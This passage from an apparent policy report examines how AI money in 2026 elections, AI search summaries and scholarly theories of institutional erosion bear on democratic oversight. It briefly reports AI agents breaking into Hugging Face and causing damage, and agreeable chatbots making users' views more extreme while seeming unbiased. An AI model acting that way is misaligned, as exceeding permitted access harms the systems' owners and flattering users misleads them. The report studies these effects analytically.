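|---|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District (Democratic primary) | $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham | – | Graham lost |
| Montana's 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint | – | Flint lost |
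| Florida's 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz | $857,000 for Scott Singer | Moskowitz won |
| Nebraska Senate | – | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts | Ricketts won |

Bores had co-written New York's RAISE Act, but the candidate who defeated him, Micah Lasher, promised to pursue the same AI rules, as Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. Bores's defeat was therefore not a clear success for Leading the Future. AI money may not have decided the race, because Lasher was the favourite and had $10 million of support from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg.

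In South Carolina, the money seems to have given Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, something to attack. Andrews called Graham "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points. Most Republicans backed by either network lost, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). But Republicans did badly across the country, so these defeats are weak evidence of how voters react to AI money.

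The networks mostly avoided close contests in the autumn. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. A network can report a high success rate by supporting candidates who were going to win anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network on which Leading the Future is modelled. Fairshake's candidates won 86 of 93 races, including all 74 in which they were favourites but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive.

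Election results could also miss the main effect. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that this spending is partly a signal to other politicians. Election results won't show whether a legislator dropped an AI bill after seeing what Bores went through. Some politicians are not deterred. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, campaigned against AI super PACs and won his state Senate race after the White House pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill. But a politician who enjoys that fight is a poor guide to how others will respond. Researchers could check whether legislators, especially those facing close primaries, sponsored fewer AI bills after Leading the Future started in August 2025.

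Super PACs account for only part of the AI industry's political money. AI industry sources gave more than $207 million to federal candidates, parties and committees this election cycle, including $42 million listed under President Trump, according to Citation Needed's *Beneficiaries*. The president has since done more than Congress to challenge state AI laws. He might have done so without the money, because his economic programme already depended heavily on the AI industry.

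If this spending works, it weakens oversight directly, without first leaving voters worse informed. It would still reinforce itself if light regulation made the companies richer and they spent the extra money on the next election. So far the networks have partly cancelled each other out, and Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still has about $20 million that it can spend on further attempts.

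### What AI summaries do to news publishers

Many search engines now answer questions at the top of the results page, using text from news sites and other sources. Readers satisfied with the answer don't visit the sites, which lose advertising income and chances to gain subscribers.

The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 for *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results* (2025). They clicked on an ordinary search result in 15 percent of visits to pages without an AI summary. On pages with one, they clicked on an ordinary result in 8 percent of visits and on a link inside the summary in 1 percent.

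About 18 percent of the searches produced a summary. If summaries caused the whole difference, they would have cut clicks on ordinary results from 15 per 100 searches to about 13.7, a fall of 8 percent. If half of all searches produced a summary, the fall would be 23 percent. The true effect could be smaller, because Google shows summaries more often for questions, and people might have found the answer to a simple question without clicking, even without a summary.

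Later figures are worse for publishers. The Reuters Institute's *Journalism, Media, and Technology Trends and Predictions 2026* (Newman, 2026) reports data from the analytics company Chartbeat showing that Google searches sent about a third fewer readers to news sites in the year to November 2025. At Pew's click rates, AI summaries would have to appear on about 70 percent of searches to explain a drop that large. Either summaries had become that common, or they reduced traffic to news sites more than to other sites, or something else was also reducing it. Google disputes the general picture and has said the total number of clicks it sends to websites is fairly stable.

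This is reasonably good evidence that AI reduces publishers' traffic, but the effect on income varies. A newspaper with many loyal subscribers loses less than one that depends on advertisements and occasional readers. Nobody seems to have measured how many reporters have lost their jobs because of AI summaries, or how many of those reporters covered a legislature. In the studies of newspapers by Snyder and Strömberg and by Myers, even fairly large differences in coverage changed legislators' behaviour only slightly.

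It is also unclear whether better oversight would help much. In December 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether Google breaks competition law by using publishers' work in AI answers without paying them fairly or giving them a real chance to refuse. A right to refuse would help a newspaper with exclusive reporting, but it would do little for one whose story ten other sites have copied, because the AI answer could draw on those sites instead.

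### When a loop grows and when it dies out

Weak oversight and worse political information can reinforce each other without the harm growing out of control. Suppose AI does 10 units of harm to political information, and each round of harm weakens oversight enough to cause further harm equal to a fraction *g* of that round. If *g* is 0.3, the next round adds 3 units, the one after it adds 0.9, and the additions soon become negligible.

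The total harm, *T*, is the original harm, *h*, plus a fraction *g* of the total itself, so *T* = *h* + *gT*, or *T* = *h* / (1 − *g*). The formula works only if *g* is below 1. At 1, every round adds another 10 units and the total never stops growing, and above 1 each round adds more harm than the last.

| *g* | After the first return | After four returns | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 13 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
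| 0.8 | 18 | 33.6 | 50 |
| 1 | 20 | 50 | No limit |

These numbers are only an illustration. No study seems to have estimated *g*, and it would be hard to estimate in time to be useful. If each return takes one two-year Congress, observers would need several years to tell a *g* of 0.8, which eventually levels off, from a *g* of 1, which doesn't.

There is some reason to expect *g* to be low, because the harm has to pass through four links to come back, and *g* is the product of the fractions each link passes on. If each passes on half, *g* is about 0.06 and the original 10 units grow to 10.7. If each passes on 80 percent, *g* is 0.41 and the total is about 17. For *g* to reach 0.8, every link would have to pass on about 95 percent, and most of the measured effects, such as those of local newspapers on legislators, are much weaker.

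This reasoning could be wrong because a link can amplify harm as well as reduce it, since one missing federal law affects the whole country for years. The routes also add up, so disclosure rules, election money and lost news income could each return a small fraction of the harm and together return a large one. On the other hand, the formula doesn't account for harm fading over time, and AI persuasion, at least, lost most of its effect within ten months.

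### Erosion or adaptation?

Some scholars think that AI weakens institutions faster than they can recover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the broadest version of this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that governments have served people partly because people could vote and partly because governments needed their taxes, labour and cooperation. If AI does most of the work, governments will need their citizens less, and citizens' usual means of influencing government will weaken. Economic power, culture and politics also affect each other, so a loss of human influence in one can spread to the others, even if no AI system seizes power.

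The 2026 elections are some evidence against this as a description of the present. Stan reports that candidates with millions of dollars of AI money lost, and that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. But Kulveit and colleagues are mostly describing a future in which AI has replaced most human work. These elections can't test that claim, because the government still depends on its citizens' taxes and labour.

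Hartzog and Silbey (2025) argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions* that the rule of law, universities and the free press depend on people who build expertise, take time over decisions and argue with one another. They say AI tools already erode expertise, let people skip the slow parts of a decision and isolate people from each other, even when used as intended.

The argument that AI destroys institutions fits the House's drafting office, where AI drafts let staff skip the conversation about what a bill should do, and the loss of readers to AI summaries. But there has been no clear surge in bills, and chatbots seem to inform people about as well as search engines do. The evidence shows that these institutions are under strain, but it doesn't show that AI is destroying them.

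Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, goes further and argues that autonomous AI is escaping the law altogether, because the law controls people by threatening to punish them, and an AI system isn't a legal person and doesn't respond to punishment. This overlooks that the law can punish the company instead. California's SB 53, for example, fines the developer for failing to report what a model did. Veitch's argument is more convincing for AI agents that run on decentralised networks with their own funds, because there may be no company to fine.

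In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue for adapting to AI. They compare it to electricity and the internet, and distinguish between the invention of a method, the development of products that use it, and the spread of those products. In their view, social effects come mainly from the spread, which usually takes decades because people and organisations change slowly. They conclude that institutions have time to respond and that governments should concentrate on resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it.

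Much of the evidence on politics supports them. Campaigns and congressional offices have only partly adopted AI, and three states passed laws on the most capable models while those models were still fairly new.

But the argument that AI spreads slowly has exceptions. AI summaries reached an enormous audience without anyone having to adopt them, because Google added them to a product people already used. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did damage before their model had spread at all. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves list the free press among the foundations of democracy that AI weakens and that need protection. Their view of the threat is fairly close to Hartzog and Silbey's, and the two pairs disagree mainly about whether institutions can recover.

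### What pushes the other way

Visible incidents can interrupt the loop by prompting legislators to act, as the Hugging Face break-in and the emails about gas heaters did. In the arithmetic above, suppose 80 percent of the harm would come back but public reaction prevents five-eighths of that. Then *g* falls from 0.8 to 0.3, and the final total falls from 50 to 14.3.

This works only for harm that people can see. When a newspaper stops sending a reporter to the state capitol, there is no incident to notice, and no one knows what stories it would have published. So the loop is probably most dangerous when it works through the slow loss of news.

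Public opinion favours more caution about AI. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) reports a September 2026 CNN poll in which more than 75 percent of Americans had fears or concerns about AI's growth. But Rogelberg cites a survey of more than 6,000 people in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen more than any other issue. People are angriest about data centres, which they can see. A legislator could satisfy those voters by opposing a local data centre without ever voting for a disclosure rule.

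AI can also help people discuss politics better. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, review experiments on AI tools for public deliberation. In one, AI suggested ways to rephrase messages between people who disagreed about politics. The participants understood each other better, but their views on policy didn't shift. On a German participation platform, a tool that recommended other people's comments increased participation. In another experiment, people became less extreme after an AI asked them to explain their reasons but gave them no new facts.

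Enríquez and colleagues favour these tools and ran some of the experiments themselves, but they acknowledge the limits. The results show that parts of AI-assisted deliberation can work in carefully designed settings, but not that they work reliably elsewhere. AI summaries of many comments tend to leave out minority views and can change with the order in which the model reads the comments, which are serious faults in a tool for sorting a legislature's mail.

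Ordinary chatbots may make discussion worse. In experiments that Enríquez and colleagues cite, chatbots that agreed with people made their views more extreme and more certain, and people thought those chatbots were unbiased. A company that wants satisfied users has a reason to build such chatbots, so better deliberation probably depends on public bodies paying for tools designed for it.

Taiwan has consulted the public on a problem that AI helped to cause. In 2024, after a wave of fraudulent online advertisements with faked celebrities, its digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen people. About 450 volunteers then discussed the problem in small online groups, on a platform that automatically managed speaking time. That July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that made large platforms check who was paying for advertisements. The law might have passed anyway, because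 the government already wanted to act, and people who volunteer for such a discussion aren't typical citizens, but the legislators did hear from people who had talked the problem through.
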